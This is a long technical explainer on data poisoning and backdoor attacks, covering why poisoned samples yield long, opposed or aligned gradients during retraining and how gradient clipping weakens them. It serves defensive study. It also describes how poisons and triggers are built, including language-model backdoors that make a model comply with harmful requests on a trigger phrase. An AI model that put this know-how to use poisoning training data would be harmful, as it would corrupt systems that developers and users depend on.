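# Why poisoned training samples produce unusual gradients during retraining, and how gradient clipping limits their effect

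## Poisoned data, gradients and retraining

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training samples so that a machine-learning model learns to make errors that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. Attackers have since targeted spam filters, malware scanners and chatbots.

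Most current models are neural networks, which learn by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the model a little at a time to reduce its errors on the training samples. For each sample, the training program computes a gradient, a vector that it uses to decide how to adjust the model. A poison, which is a training sample that an attacker has made or altered, can change the model only through its gradient. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) bases a defence on this fact. It reports that poison gradients tend to be longer than those of clean samples and to point in different directions. Limiting the length of every gradient should therefore weaken the poisons without the trainer having to find them.

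### How one sample changes a model

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. Every training input has a label $y$, and a loss function $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how poorly the model's output matches that label. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, so the loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. For a language model, the input is the text so far, the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is defined the same way.

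The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. As a vector it points in the direction of steepest increase, so the training program moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Doing this with the whole data set at every step would be slow. The program instead draws a small random set of samples, a mini-batch, computes the gradient on each one, and averages. With $B$ samples in the batch, the update is

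$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $g_i$ is the per-sample gradient of sample $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Hong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.04 and batches of 100 in one retraining run, so each per-sample gradient was multiplied by 0.0004 in the update. This factor is the same for every sample in the batch, so any difference in how much two samples affect the update must come from their gradients.

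Many trainers replace plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* that Adam averages gradients too. It rescales the step only after averaging the gradients of all the samples in a batch, so a sample with a large gradient still outweighs the others.

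### Length and direction

Two measurements describe how a poison gradient differs from a clean one. The length of a gradient, also called its $\ell_2$ norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries: $\|g\| = \sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots}$. Dividing the length of the poison gradient by the length of the clean gradient gives the magnitude ratio. The cosine similarity of two gradients $a$ and $b$ measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

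$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite.

In a model with two parameters, a clean sample might have the gradient $(3, 4)$, of length 5, and a poisoned sample the gradient $(-12, -5)$, of length 13. The poisoned gradient is $13/5 = 2.6$ times as long as the clean one. Their cosine similarity is $(-36 - 20)/(5 \times 13)$, or about −0.86, so the angle between them is roughly 150 degrees.

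In a batch of two such clean samples and one poisoned sample, the average gradient is $(-2, 1)$, so the program steps in the opposite direction, $(2, -1)$. For a small step, the loss on each clean sample changes in proportion to $3 \times 2 + 4 \times (-1) = 2$. This is positive, so the update increases the loss on the clean samples, even though they outnumber the poisoned one two to one. If the poisoned sample's gradient had the same direction but were only as long as the clean ones, the update would lower the clean loss.

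Real gradients have as many entries as the model has parameters, often more than a billion, but the same formulas apply. In a space that large, two unrelated vectors usually have a cosine similarity close to 0, so a clearly negative value is a stronger sign of conflict than it would be in two dimensions.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. NIST classes this as "availability poisoning" because the attacker aims to make the model unusable. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to reject legitimate email.

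In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a few inputs chosen in advance and behave normally on everything else. For example, the attacker might want it to label particular pictures of dogs as fish.

In backdoor poisoning, the error depends on a trigger, a pattern the attacker can later add to any input. NIST's standard example is BadNets (2017), in which researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The trigger can also be a phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on poisoned samples that taught it to comply with harmful requests followed by trigger words, and to refuse them otherwise.

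In all these attacks, the attacker controls only the samples. The attackers Hong and colleagues consider can prepare poisons in advance and choose how many to add and when, but they cannot change the model's parameters or the training code. The victim's own program computes every gradient, so a data poisoner has to find a sample on which the victim's model produces a useful one. NIST uses a separate name, model poisoning, for attacks that modify the model directly. These attacks are a particular danger in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send only their updates to a central server, because a malicious participant can send any vector.

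The attacker is still capable despite that restriction. Hong and colleagues assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows at least part of the training data, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. Someone with a good copy of the model can work out what gradient a poison will produce before submitting it.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

The simplest poison is an ordinary sample with a false label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classes such samples as "dirty-label" poisons and contrasts them with "clean-label" poisons, whose labels a human checker would accept. In a clean-label poison, the attacker has altered the sample's content but left a correct label on it.

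Poisoned samples with correct labels matter because attackers often can't control the labels. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus software or some other outside process labels it. An attacker who can set labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by mislabeling a handful of samples, so most research on targeted poisoning deals with correctly labeled samples.

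A training sample can mislead a model even when its label is correct. In the dog and fish case, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a fish. It still looks like a fish to a person, but the numbers that represent it inside the network are now close to those of the dog picture that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The label "fish" is therefore correct for the picture but doesn't match the network's representation of it.

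### Feature collision and feature insertion

Hong and colleagues divide attacks across these categories into two types, feature collision and feature insertion, which relate more directly to gradients. A feature is anything in the input that the model uses to decide on a label, such as the outline of a sleeve. In feature collision, the poisoned samples contain features that the model already uses but have a label that contradicts them. In feature insertion, the model learns a new feature from the poisoned samples and associates it with the attacker's label.

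Their examples come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten categories. To produce a collision, they overlaid a picture of a coat on a picture of a dress and kept the label "dress". The more of the coat shows, the more the sample contradicts what the model has learned about coats. For an insertion, they put a white square in the top-left corner of images from any category and labelled them all "coat". The squares ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the picture. White squares in corners have nothing to do with clothing, so a model trained on clean images has not learned to associate them with any category.

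The two mechanisms overlap more than their definitions suggest. An image of a shirt with a white square and the label "coat" still shows a shirt's collar and sleeves, which contradict the label. It differs from a pure collision because the model can learn that the square means "coat" and still classify ordinary shirts as shirts. An image of a coat labeled "dress", with no other distinguishing mark, gives the model no separate feature to associate with the wrong label. According to Hong and colleagues' analysis, targeted attacks use both mechanisms.

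"Feature collision" also has a narrower sense in the literature. NIST uses it for the technique that produced the altered fish, in which a poisoned sample and its target have nearly the same internal representation in the network. That technique also fits the broader definition, since the network is trained on dog-like features labeled "fish".

### Training from scratch and retraining

Training from scratch starts with random parameter values, when the model has not yet learned from any sample, clean or poisoned. Retraining continues training a model that already works. Cinà and colleagues describe a common form, fine-tuning, in which the trainer freezes the part of the network that turns inputs into features and adjusts only the classifier. Other trainers update every parameter.

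Retraining is now routine. Thinking Machines lets customers fine-tune its model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thomson Reuters built its legal model by further training an open model, most recently Qwen 3.5, on content from its own services, such as the legal database Westlaw, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). The company has changed the underlying model many times and expects to keep doing so (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

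Developers periodically retrain other models on data from the models' own use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into a training signal and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. This is reinforcement learning, so the training program uses a reward instead of a label, but it still adjusts the parameters of a model already in service.

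These cases differ in how easily an outsider could reach the data. Thomson Reuters trains on material it owns, while Cursor's signal comes from whoever uses the product. Souly and colleagues note that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of tampering with the public web. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time spammers sent Google's Gmail filter millions of emails to change how it classified messages. NIST observes that in such cases the attackers struck after the model's release and relied on its continuous updating.

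Hong and colleagues retrained their models on the original training set with poisons added, so the models had already seen every clean sample many times. When a company fine-tunes a model on new documents, the clean samples are new to the model too. Models usually have a smaller loss on familiar samples, so the contrast between poisons and clean samples may be smaller during such fine-tuning.

### The argument for clipping

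Hong and colleagues' case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Poison gradients are longer than clean gradients.
2. Poison gradients point in a different direction from clean gradients.
3. A sample's pull on the update grows with the length of its gradient.
4. Per-sample clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length to exactly that length, caps the length.

Therefore, clipping reduces the poisons' pull on the update.

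The third premise follows from the update formula, and the fourth is true by construction. The first two depend on how poisons behave in practice, and they can hold for one attack and fail for another. Hong and colleagues claim only that poison gradients are longer on average. The argument needs both of these premises. A long poison gradient that pointed the same way as the clean ones would only speed up training. If poison gradients were no longer than clean ones, clipping would shorten both alike and would not help the defender.

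Hong and colleagues coined the term "gradient shaping" for the wider goal of reducing the differences between poison and clean gradients, in both length and direction, before the gradients change the model. Clipping addresses only length, since a clipped gradient keeps its direction.

Lee and colleagues propose a different defence based on the same observation, that poison gradients are often much longer than clean ones and so bias the average. Their program looks for the outlying vectors in each batch and removes them before averaging. They caution that an attack might exist that hardly biases any single update but still achieves its aim over the whole of training. Limiting the bias of each step, whether by removing outliers or by clipping, would not be enough against such an attack.

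## Why a poison's gradient is long in a trained model

The length of a sample's gradient depends largely on how far the model's prediction is from the sample's label. A trained model predicts the labels of most clean samples well, so their gradients are short, but it gives almost no probability to the labels of many poisons, which makes their gradients long.

### The last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn the input into a list of numbers $h$, the feature vector. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per class, which gives one score, or logit, per class: $z = Wh$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

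$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss on a sample with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Substituting the softmax formula gives

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the label's own logit and nothing for the others. In vector form,

$$\nabla_z L = p - e_y = r,$$

where $e_y$ is the label written as a vector of zeros and a one. The vector $r$ is the residual. Ren (2025), in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares it to a force that moves the model's prediction toward the label.

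Each entry $W_{kj}$ affects the loss only by multiplying feature $h_j$ in logit $z_k$, so its derivative is $r_k h_j$. The full gradient of the last layer is therefore the residual times the features, $\nabla_W L = r h^\top$. The sum of its squared entries splits into two factors, $\sum_k r_k^2$ and $\sum_j h_j^2$, and taking the square root gives

$$\|\nabla_W L\| = \|r\| \, \|h\|.$$

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, 2020) use the same product for logistic regression, the two-class case. They point out that standard poisoning attacks concentrate on the first factor, the residual. If an attacker doubles it while the length of the input stays fixed, half as many poisons have the same effect. The residual is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$, though, or about 1.41, which it approaches when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class.

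### Deeper layers

Parameters in earlier layers affect the loss by changing the logits. The network's Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one row per class and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient over all parameters is

$$g = J^\top r = \sum_k r_k \psi_k,$$

where $\psi_k$, the $k$-th row of $J$, is the gradient of logit $k$. The label appears only in $r$. Changing an image's label therefore changes the residual and leaves the Jacobian as it was.

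The length of $g$ also depends on the lengths of the logit gradients and the angles between them. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, explain that if the logit gradients are roughly perpendicular and have about the same length $c$ for every class and sample, then $\|g\| \approx c\,\|r\|$, so the residual alone is a good guide to the length of $g$. Their experiments with image classifiers suggest that this approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs (passes through the training data). *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) still relies on essentially the same assumption.

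The approximation may be less accurate for poisons, because $c$ depends on the input and the attacker chooses the input. It is safer for an ordinary image with a false label than for an image the attacker has altered.

A language model makes one prediction per token, so a single text has many residuals, and its gradient is usually the average over all of them. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) studies attacks in which the poisoned answers include an invitation to click on a malicious link. A model that has never seen this invitation will have large residuals where it begins, while the rest of the answer may be predictable. The length of the averaged gradient therefore depends on how much of the text is unexpected.

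### From an untrained model to a trained one

Suppose a trained model sorts images into ten classes. For one image it gives its preferred class a probability of 0.98 and divides the other 0.02 equally among the remaining nine, about 0.0022 each. If the preferred class is also the label, the residual has an entry of −0.02 for the label and nine entries of 0.0022. Its length is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 9 \times 0.0022^2} \approx 0.021.$$

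If the label is one of the other nine classes, the residual has 0.98 for the preferred class, −0.998 for the label and 0.0022 for the remaining eight:

$$\sqrt{0.98^2 + 0.998^2 + 8 \times 0.0022^2} \approx 1.40.$$

The image has the same feature vector under both labels, so the last-layer gradient is about 66 times as long with the wrong label as with the correct one.

An untrained model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 produces no such difference. Whatever the label, the residual has one entry of −0.9 and nine of 0.1, and its length is about 0.95. The same calculation at stages in between gives:

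| Probability of the true class | Residual length, correct label | Residual length, wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (untrained) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.34 | 13 |
| 0.98 | 0.021 | 1.40 | 66 |
| 0.999 | 0.0011 | 1.41 | 1,340 |

Between the untrained model and the model at 0.98, the wrong label's residual grows by only about half, while the correct label's shrinks by a factor of 45. Poisons therefore stand out in retraining mainly because the clean gradients have become much shorter. Hong and colleagues give the same explanation for their finding that the magnitude ratio was higher when they retrained a model than when they trained one from scratch. Their comparison is only suggestive, since the model trained from scratch was linear with two classes and the retrained model was a neural network with ten.

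In an untrained model, gradient length depends more on the input than on the label. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, averaged gradient lengths over several untrained networks for images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These averages correlated strongly with the length of each image as a vector of pixel values. The formula explains the correlation. When every prediction is close to uniform, the residuals are all about equally long, so only the other factor varies.

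Kirsch was checking a surprising claim by Paul and colleagues that gradient lengths in untrained networks could identify the most useful training samples. The result came from a software bug that loaded the latest saved network instead of the untrained one. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper.

Measured magnitude ratios are far below 66, partly because real clean samples vary. If 95 of every 100 clean samples have a residual of 0.021 and the other five have a residual of 1.2, the average is about 0.08. A residual of 1.40 is then only about 17 times the average. When a company retrains on unfamiliar documents, the rows for 0.50 and 0.90 may also be more realistic than the row for 0.98.

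### Why a correct label can still give a large residual

The last layer computes its prediction from the feature vector alone. In the dog and fish attack, the altered fish has nearly the same feature vector as the dog picture, so if the model gives the dog picture a probability of 0.98 for "dog", it gives the altered fish nearly the same probability. Because the altered fish is labelled "fish", the residual is about 1.40, as it would be for a dog picture mislabelled "fish".

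The feature vectors don't have to match exactly for the residual to be long. Logits change in proportion to the features, so a feature vector halfway between a typical fish and a typical dog has logits halfway between theirs. In the ten-class example, the model then gives "fish" and "dog" a probability of 0.42 each, and the residual's length is 0.72, still 34 times the clean value.

If the trainer freezes the earlier layers and adjusts only the last one, the whole gradient is the product of the residual and the features. The last layer can then fit the poison only by changing how it treats dog-like features, which is what the attacker wants. If the trainer updates every layer, the earlier layers can learn to represent the altered fish differently from the dog. The residual may then shrink without the network classifying the dog as a fish.

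### How a backdoor sample's gradient shortens

At first, a shirt with a white square and the label "coat" is much like any other mislabelled shirt. The model has not learned to use the square, so it predicts "shirt" and the residual is about 1.40. Retraining then raises the logit for "coat" when the square is present. In the ten-class example, a rise of about 6 makes "shirt" and "coat" equally probable and halves the residual to about 0.7. A rise of about 10 increases the probability of "coat" to 0.98 and reduces the residual to about 0.03.

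This can happen quickly because every patched image contains the same square, so learning from one of them also reduces the loss on the others. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), gradients from a constant trigger add up across a batch, while the more varied gradients of clean samples partly cancel. Hong and colleagues saw the poison gradients shorten when they retrained a network for 20 epochs with patched images equal to 1% of the training set. These gradients were much longer than the clean ones in the early epochs, but the difference had shrunk by the end.

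When a model is trained from scratch, this gap in gradient length is absent at first, and the poisons can later have shorter gradients than the clean samples. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on the poisons than on the clean samples, and in six, the average loss on the poisons was almost zero after two epochs. A loss near zero means a residual near zero, so these poisons probably had shorter gradients than many clean samples for much of training.

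*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, appears to contradict this. It reports that poison gradients had much larger norms than clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, especially in early epochs. However, an earlier version of the paper describes the quantity as the norm of the average gradient. If the reported norms are of averages, they are weak evidence about individual samples. Poison gradients that all push toward one class can have a long average even when each is short, whereas clean gradients that push toward ten classes cancel.

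How quickly a poison's gradient shortens also depends on how reliably the trigger reaches the model intact. In some *BackdoorBench* runs with a small patch, the loss on poisons fell more slowly than the loss on clean samples. The suggested reason is that random changes to the images during training, such as shifting or cropping, disrupted the patch. Li and colleagues made no such changes, and in their experiments the small-patch attack was one of six that the model learned within two epochs.

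In a feature collision, the model has no such easy way to shorten the poison gradients. Suppose the data contain 6,000 coats labelled "coat" and 100 labelled "dress", and the model cannot tell the two groups apart. The total loss is lowest when the model gives every image a probability of 6,000/6,100, or 0.984, for "coat" and 0.016 for "dress". The clean residuals then have a length of 0.023 and the poison residuals 1.39. The ratio is exactly 60, the number of clean coats per poison, and further training doesn't reduce it. Real images are never quite identical, though, so a large network can eventually shorten the poison gradients by memorising the individual poisons.

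### Short poison gradients and long clean ones

How a longer feature vector affects the gradient depends on the label. In the ten-class example, doubling the feature vector doubles every logit, which makes the model's prediction more extreme. If the label is wrong, the last-layer gradient becomes about twice as long, because the residual is already near its maximum. If the label is the class the model predicts, the residual shrinks so much that the gradient falls to less than 1/200 of its original length.

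Some poisons fall into this second group. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, tests two backdoor attacks that put a trigger only on images already in the target class. In one, the trigger is a perturbation that pushes images strongly toward that class. A trained model would probably predict the label more confidently for the poisoned image than for the original, so the poisoned image's gradient may be shorter.

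A poison also has a short gradient if the model has already fitted it, so a short gradient can mean that the attack has worked. If an earlier round of training included the same patched images, the model predicts "coat" for any image with the square, and the residual is small from the first step of the next round.

Clean samples can have long gradients too. A model may give a dress with an unusual cut a high probability of being a coat, and the correct label then produces a residual well above 1. Paul and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images with the longest residuals tended to be unrepresentative of their class, to have odd angles or backgrounds, or to be mislabelled. When they trained on only 40% of the data, they got the best accuracy by leaving out about 500 of the images with the longest residuals. After they randomised 10% of the labels, they got the best accuracy by leaving out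 more of these images.

Gradient length cannot distinguish a poisoned sample from an innocent labelling error. If an annotator labels a shirt "coat" by accident and an attacker gives the same shirt that label on purpose, the two samples have the same gradient, because it depends only on the input, the label and the current parameters. A long gradient is therefore evidence that the current model fits a sample poorly, not that someone made the sample to do harm. Clipping shortens long gradients whatever their cause, including those of rare clean samples.

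A defender needs some property other than gradient length to identify poisons. Zhao and colleagues measure how evenly each text's output-layer gradient spreads over different directions, using a score that ignores length. They expect a poison's gradient to spread more evenly because the poison has to teach the model the trigger as well as the ordinary task. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter language model, their filter removed every poison, but on one question-answering dataset more than 40% of the samples it removed were clean.

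## Why a poison's gradient points in a different direction

A sample's gradient direction depends on which way its label moves the prediction and on which features the sample contains. Some poisons have gradients that point opposite to the clean ones, some nearly perpendicular to them, and some in a similar direction to those of other samples in their class.

### The cosine as a product

In the last layer, a sample with residual $r$ and features $h$ has the gradient $rh^\top$. For two samples, the sum of the products of matching entries splits into two factors:

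$$g \cdot g' = \sum_{k,j} (r_k h_j)(r'_k h'_j) = (r \cdot r')(h \cdot h').$$

The gradients have lengths $\|r\|\|h\|$ and $\|r'\|\|h'\|$, so dividing by both gives

$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r') \times \cos(h, h').$$

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa et al., 2020) derives this formula in a study of how to explain a prediction by pointing to similar training samples.

In a two-class model that gives the first class probability $p$, the residual is $-(1-p)(1,-1)$ if the label is the first class and $p(1,-1)$ if it is the second. The gradients of two samples with identical features and opposite labels therefore have a cosine similarity of −1, however confident the model is.

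With ten classes the conflict is less complete. In the earlier example, where the model gives its preferred class 0.98 and divides the other 0.02 equally, the residual is $(-0.02, 0.0022, 0.0022, \dots)$ with the correct label and $(0.98, -0.998, 0.0022, \dots)$ with a wrong one. Their cosine is

$$\frac{-0.0218}{0.0211 \times 1.399} \approx -0.74.$$

Training on the correct label takes probability from all nine other classes, while training on the wrong label moves it to one specific class. If the leftover 0.02 of probability were all on the wrong label, the cosine between the two gradients would be −1. If it were all on a third class, the cosine would be about −0.48. In an untrained model that gives every class a probability of 0.1, the cosine is only −0.11. Most of the conflict in direction therefore develops as the model learns, as does most of the gap in length.

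Hanawa and colleagues also point out that the residuals of two samples with the same label never have a negative cosine, because the label's own entry is zero or negative in both and every other entry is zero or positive. In many networks the features are never negative, because the layer before the last replaces negative values with zero. In the last layer of such a network, a poison's gradient can oppose only the gradients of clean samples with a different label.

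The formula is exact only for the last layer, because in earlier layers the gradient's direction also depends on each sample's Jacobian. Two copies of one image with different labels have the same Jacobian, so in a two-class model their gradients point in exactly opposite directions in every layer. The figure of −0.74 also holds for the whole ten-class network if the logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long. For different images, Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals' cosine still mattered a great deal in a convolutional network, but it did no better than chance at matching images from the same subcategory within a class.

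### Opposed gradients

Feature collisions produce poison gradients that oppose the clean ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, work out the effect of combining two such gradients in one step. If $a$ is the clean samples' contribution to the averaged gradient and $b$ the poisons', a small step changes the clean loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\|a\|^2 + a \cdot b\right).$$

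When $a \cdot b$ is zero, the clean loss falls as fast as it would without the poisons. When $a \cdot b$ is negative, the clean loss falls more slowly, and it rises if $a \cdot b$ is below $-\|a\|^2$. At a cosine of −0.74, the clean loss rises when the poisons' contribution is more than 1.35 times as long as the clean one.

Because the poison gradient is much longer, a few poisons can offset many clean samples. In the ten-class example, one coat labelled "dress" cancels the progress from 49 correctly labelled coats with the same features. The clean gradients grow as the poisons make the model less accurate on these coats. If the probability of "coat" falls from 0.98 to 0.90, each clean residual becomes five times as long, and one poison balances only 9 clean coats. An attacker who relies on collision therefore needs more poisons the further they want to move the model.

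Hong and colleagues expect indiscriminate attacks in general to produce gradients nearly opposite to clean gradients, since these attackers want to disturb the clean gradients as much as possible. They infer this from their experiments with coats and dresses, not from measurements of each attack.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients

A shirt with a white square and the label "coat" has features of two kinds. If the square activates features that no clean image activates, the feature vector is a sum, $h = h_{\text{shirt}} + h_{\text{square}}$, and so is the gradient:

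$$g = r\,h_{\text{shirt}}^\top + r\,h_{\text{square}}^\top.$$

The shirt part of the poison's gradient changes weights that clean shirts also use, and it points partly against their gradients. The square part changes only the weights that connect the square to the labels. Every clean gradient is zero for those weights, so the square part is perpendicular to all of them. Without the square, the cosine between the poison's gradient and a clean shirt's gradient would be −0.74. It is −0.52 if the square's feature vector is as long as the shirt's, and −0.23 if it is three times as long.

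Clean samples don't reverse changes to the square's weights, so small changes accumulate from batch to batch. As the model learns the square, the poison's residual shrinks, which also reduces its conflict with clean samples over how to classify ordinary shirts.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this for linear models in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the poison's direction, the poisoned model makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a clean model. Only the usual penalty on large weights limits the new weight. Their formula for how large a single poison must be multiplies the number of clean samples by a bound on those samples' overlap with the poison's direction, so when there is no overlap, the number of clean samples doesn't affect the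 required size.

In practice, poisoned samples overlap with clean data to varying degrees. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that a trigger of fixed size works best along the direction in which clean data become sparse fastest. The clean samples there provide little evidence against the attacker's label.

Trigger strength can also make up for a small number of poisons. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a two-class problem in which the attacker shifts a fraction of one class along a trigger direction and flips the labels. Each poison changes a linear model's weights in proportion to the trigger's strength, and a triggered input multiplies that change by the strength again. So an attacker with a hundredth as many poisons needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a feature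 that detects the trigger, a trigger about three times as strong is enough.

In the same analysis, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poison fraction, so a small attack hardly affects clean accuracy. This is because the poisons make one class slightly easier to recognise and the other slightly harder, and the two effects nearly cancel. The result also holds when the trigger overlaps with the difference between the classes, so it doesn't mean the poison gradients are perpendicular to the clean ones.

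Nguyen and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a setting without an attacker. They fine-tune a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on known samples. The gradients for these two goals conflict when the new batch is familiar, but the theory predicts that they are nearly perpendicular when it is very unfamiliar, so learning on the known samples continues unhindered. The proof covers only extreme cases, but they also measured the conflict under milder changes in the data and found it weaker on the unfamiliar batch in nine of ten data sets.

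*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 backdoor attacks on how close their gradients come to a right angle with those of the ordinary task. Most pairs of clean samples also have gradients that are close to perpendicular, so a right angle is not suspicious in itself. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) argues that the gradients of clean samples from different classes become more perpendicular as a model grows confident. But in the ten-class example, the cosine of two such residuals is −0.11 at every level of confidence. The dot product of the gradients tends to zero only because both gradients become shorter.

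### Gradients aligned with the attacker's target

To make a model classify a particular picture of a dog as a fish, an attacker could add that picture to the training data with the label "fish". Its gradient would point in the direction the attacker wants, but a human checker would notice the wrong label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced an alternative called gradient matching. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled dog picture. Reducing the loss on these images during training then also reduces the loss on the dog picture with the label "fish", even though the model never trains on that picture.

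Geiping and colleagues match the gradients' direction but not their length, because the length varies greatly during training. They prove that each sufficiently small step lowers the attacker's loss if the whole training gradient has a positive cosine with the target's gradient. The whole gradient includes the gradients of the clean dog images, which point the other way, so the poisons have to outweigh them. The alignment also has to last throughout training, although the attacker creates it for only one set of parameter values. Geiping and colleagues call the assumption that it lasts their strongest, and the cosine stayed positive in the network they tracked.

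The altered fish whose features match the dog's has the same last-layer gradient as the mislabelled dog, because the two share the same features and label. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) note in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that attacks that match features therefore also align gradients when the trainer adjusts only that layer.

A partly altered fish can be much harder to spot. Suppose typical fish and dogs have perpendicular feature vectors of equal length, and the altered fish lies 30 degrees from the typical fish and 60 degrees from the dog. The ten-class model then gives it a probability of 0.87 for "fish" and 0.09 for "dog", so both its label and the model's prediction are correct. In the last layer, its gradient has these cosines:

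- 0.74 with a typical clean fish
- 0.49 with the dog mislabelled "fish"
- −0.31 with a typical clean dog

A typical unaltered fish would have a cosine of 0 with both dogs. The poison is only a little unusual among other fish, yet each training step on it moves the model's prediction for the dog toward "fish". Gradient matching uses the parameters of every layer, so its poisons don't need this much overlap with the dog's features. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, the poisons' features were distributed like those of clean images.

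### Long harmless gradients and short harmful ones

The partly altered fish has a residual of length 0.16, about a ninth of the mislabelled dog's. A dark but correctly labelled photograph of a shirt, with features that resemble those of all ten classes equally, has a longer residual than the fish. The model gives each class a probability of 0.1, so the residual's length is 0.95. If all feature vectors are equally long, the shirt's last-layer gradient is about six times as long as the altered fish's.

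The shirt's gradient is nevertheless harmless. Its residual points in the same direction as a clear shirt's, and their features overlap, so the cosine between their gradients is 0.32. Its cosine with the gradient of a typical sample of any other class is about −0.04. Clipping at a length between those of the shirt's and the fish's gradients would shorten only the shirt's.

Yang and colleagues likewise report that the poisons responsible for an attack's success were not the samples with the highest loss.

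A gradient's effect on other samples depends on its length as well as its direction. For each test sample, Hanawa and colleagues found the training sample with the most similar gradient and checked whether it belonged to the class the model had predicted. When they measured similarity by cosine, which ignores length, it did in 99.6% of cases on average. When they used the dot product $g \cdot g'$, which includes length, the figure fell to 70%, because a few training samples with very long gradients ranked highest regardless of class. A small step along one sample's gradient changes another sample's loss in proportion to this product, so a long enough gradient can have a large effect even on samples whose gradients are almost perpendicular to it.

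### Different from what?

A poison's gradient can only be unusual relative to other gradients, and the answer depends on which ones. For a shirt that an attacker has labelled "coat", the ten-class model gives these values:

| Compared with | Cosine of the residuals |
|---|---|
| A clean shirt | −0.74 |
| A clean coat | 0.75 |
| A clean bag | 0.00 |
| Another shirt labelled "coat" | 1.00 |
| A dress labelled "coat" | 0.51 |

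A poisoned sample's output error points against the errors of clean samples from its original class and partly in the same direction as the errors of clean samples from the class on its label. How closely the gradients follow this pattern depends on the features. If shirts and coats have perpendicular features, the last-layer gradient of a shirt labeled as a coat is perpendicular to that of a clean coat.

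Comparing the poison's gradient with the mean clean gradient understates the conflict. If all ten classes are equally common and have perpendicular features, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.23, because the other nine classes make the mean longer without adding to the conflict. With a hundred classes, it would be about −0.07.

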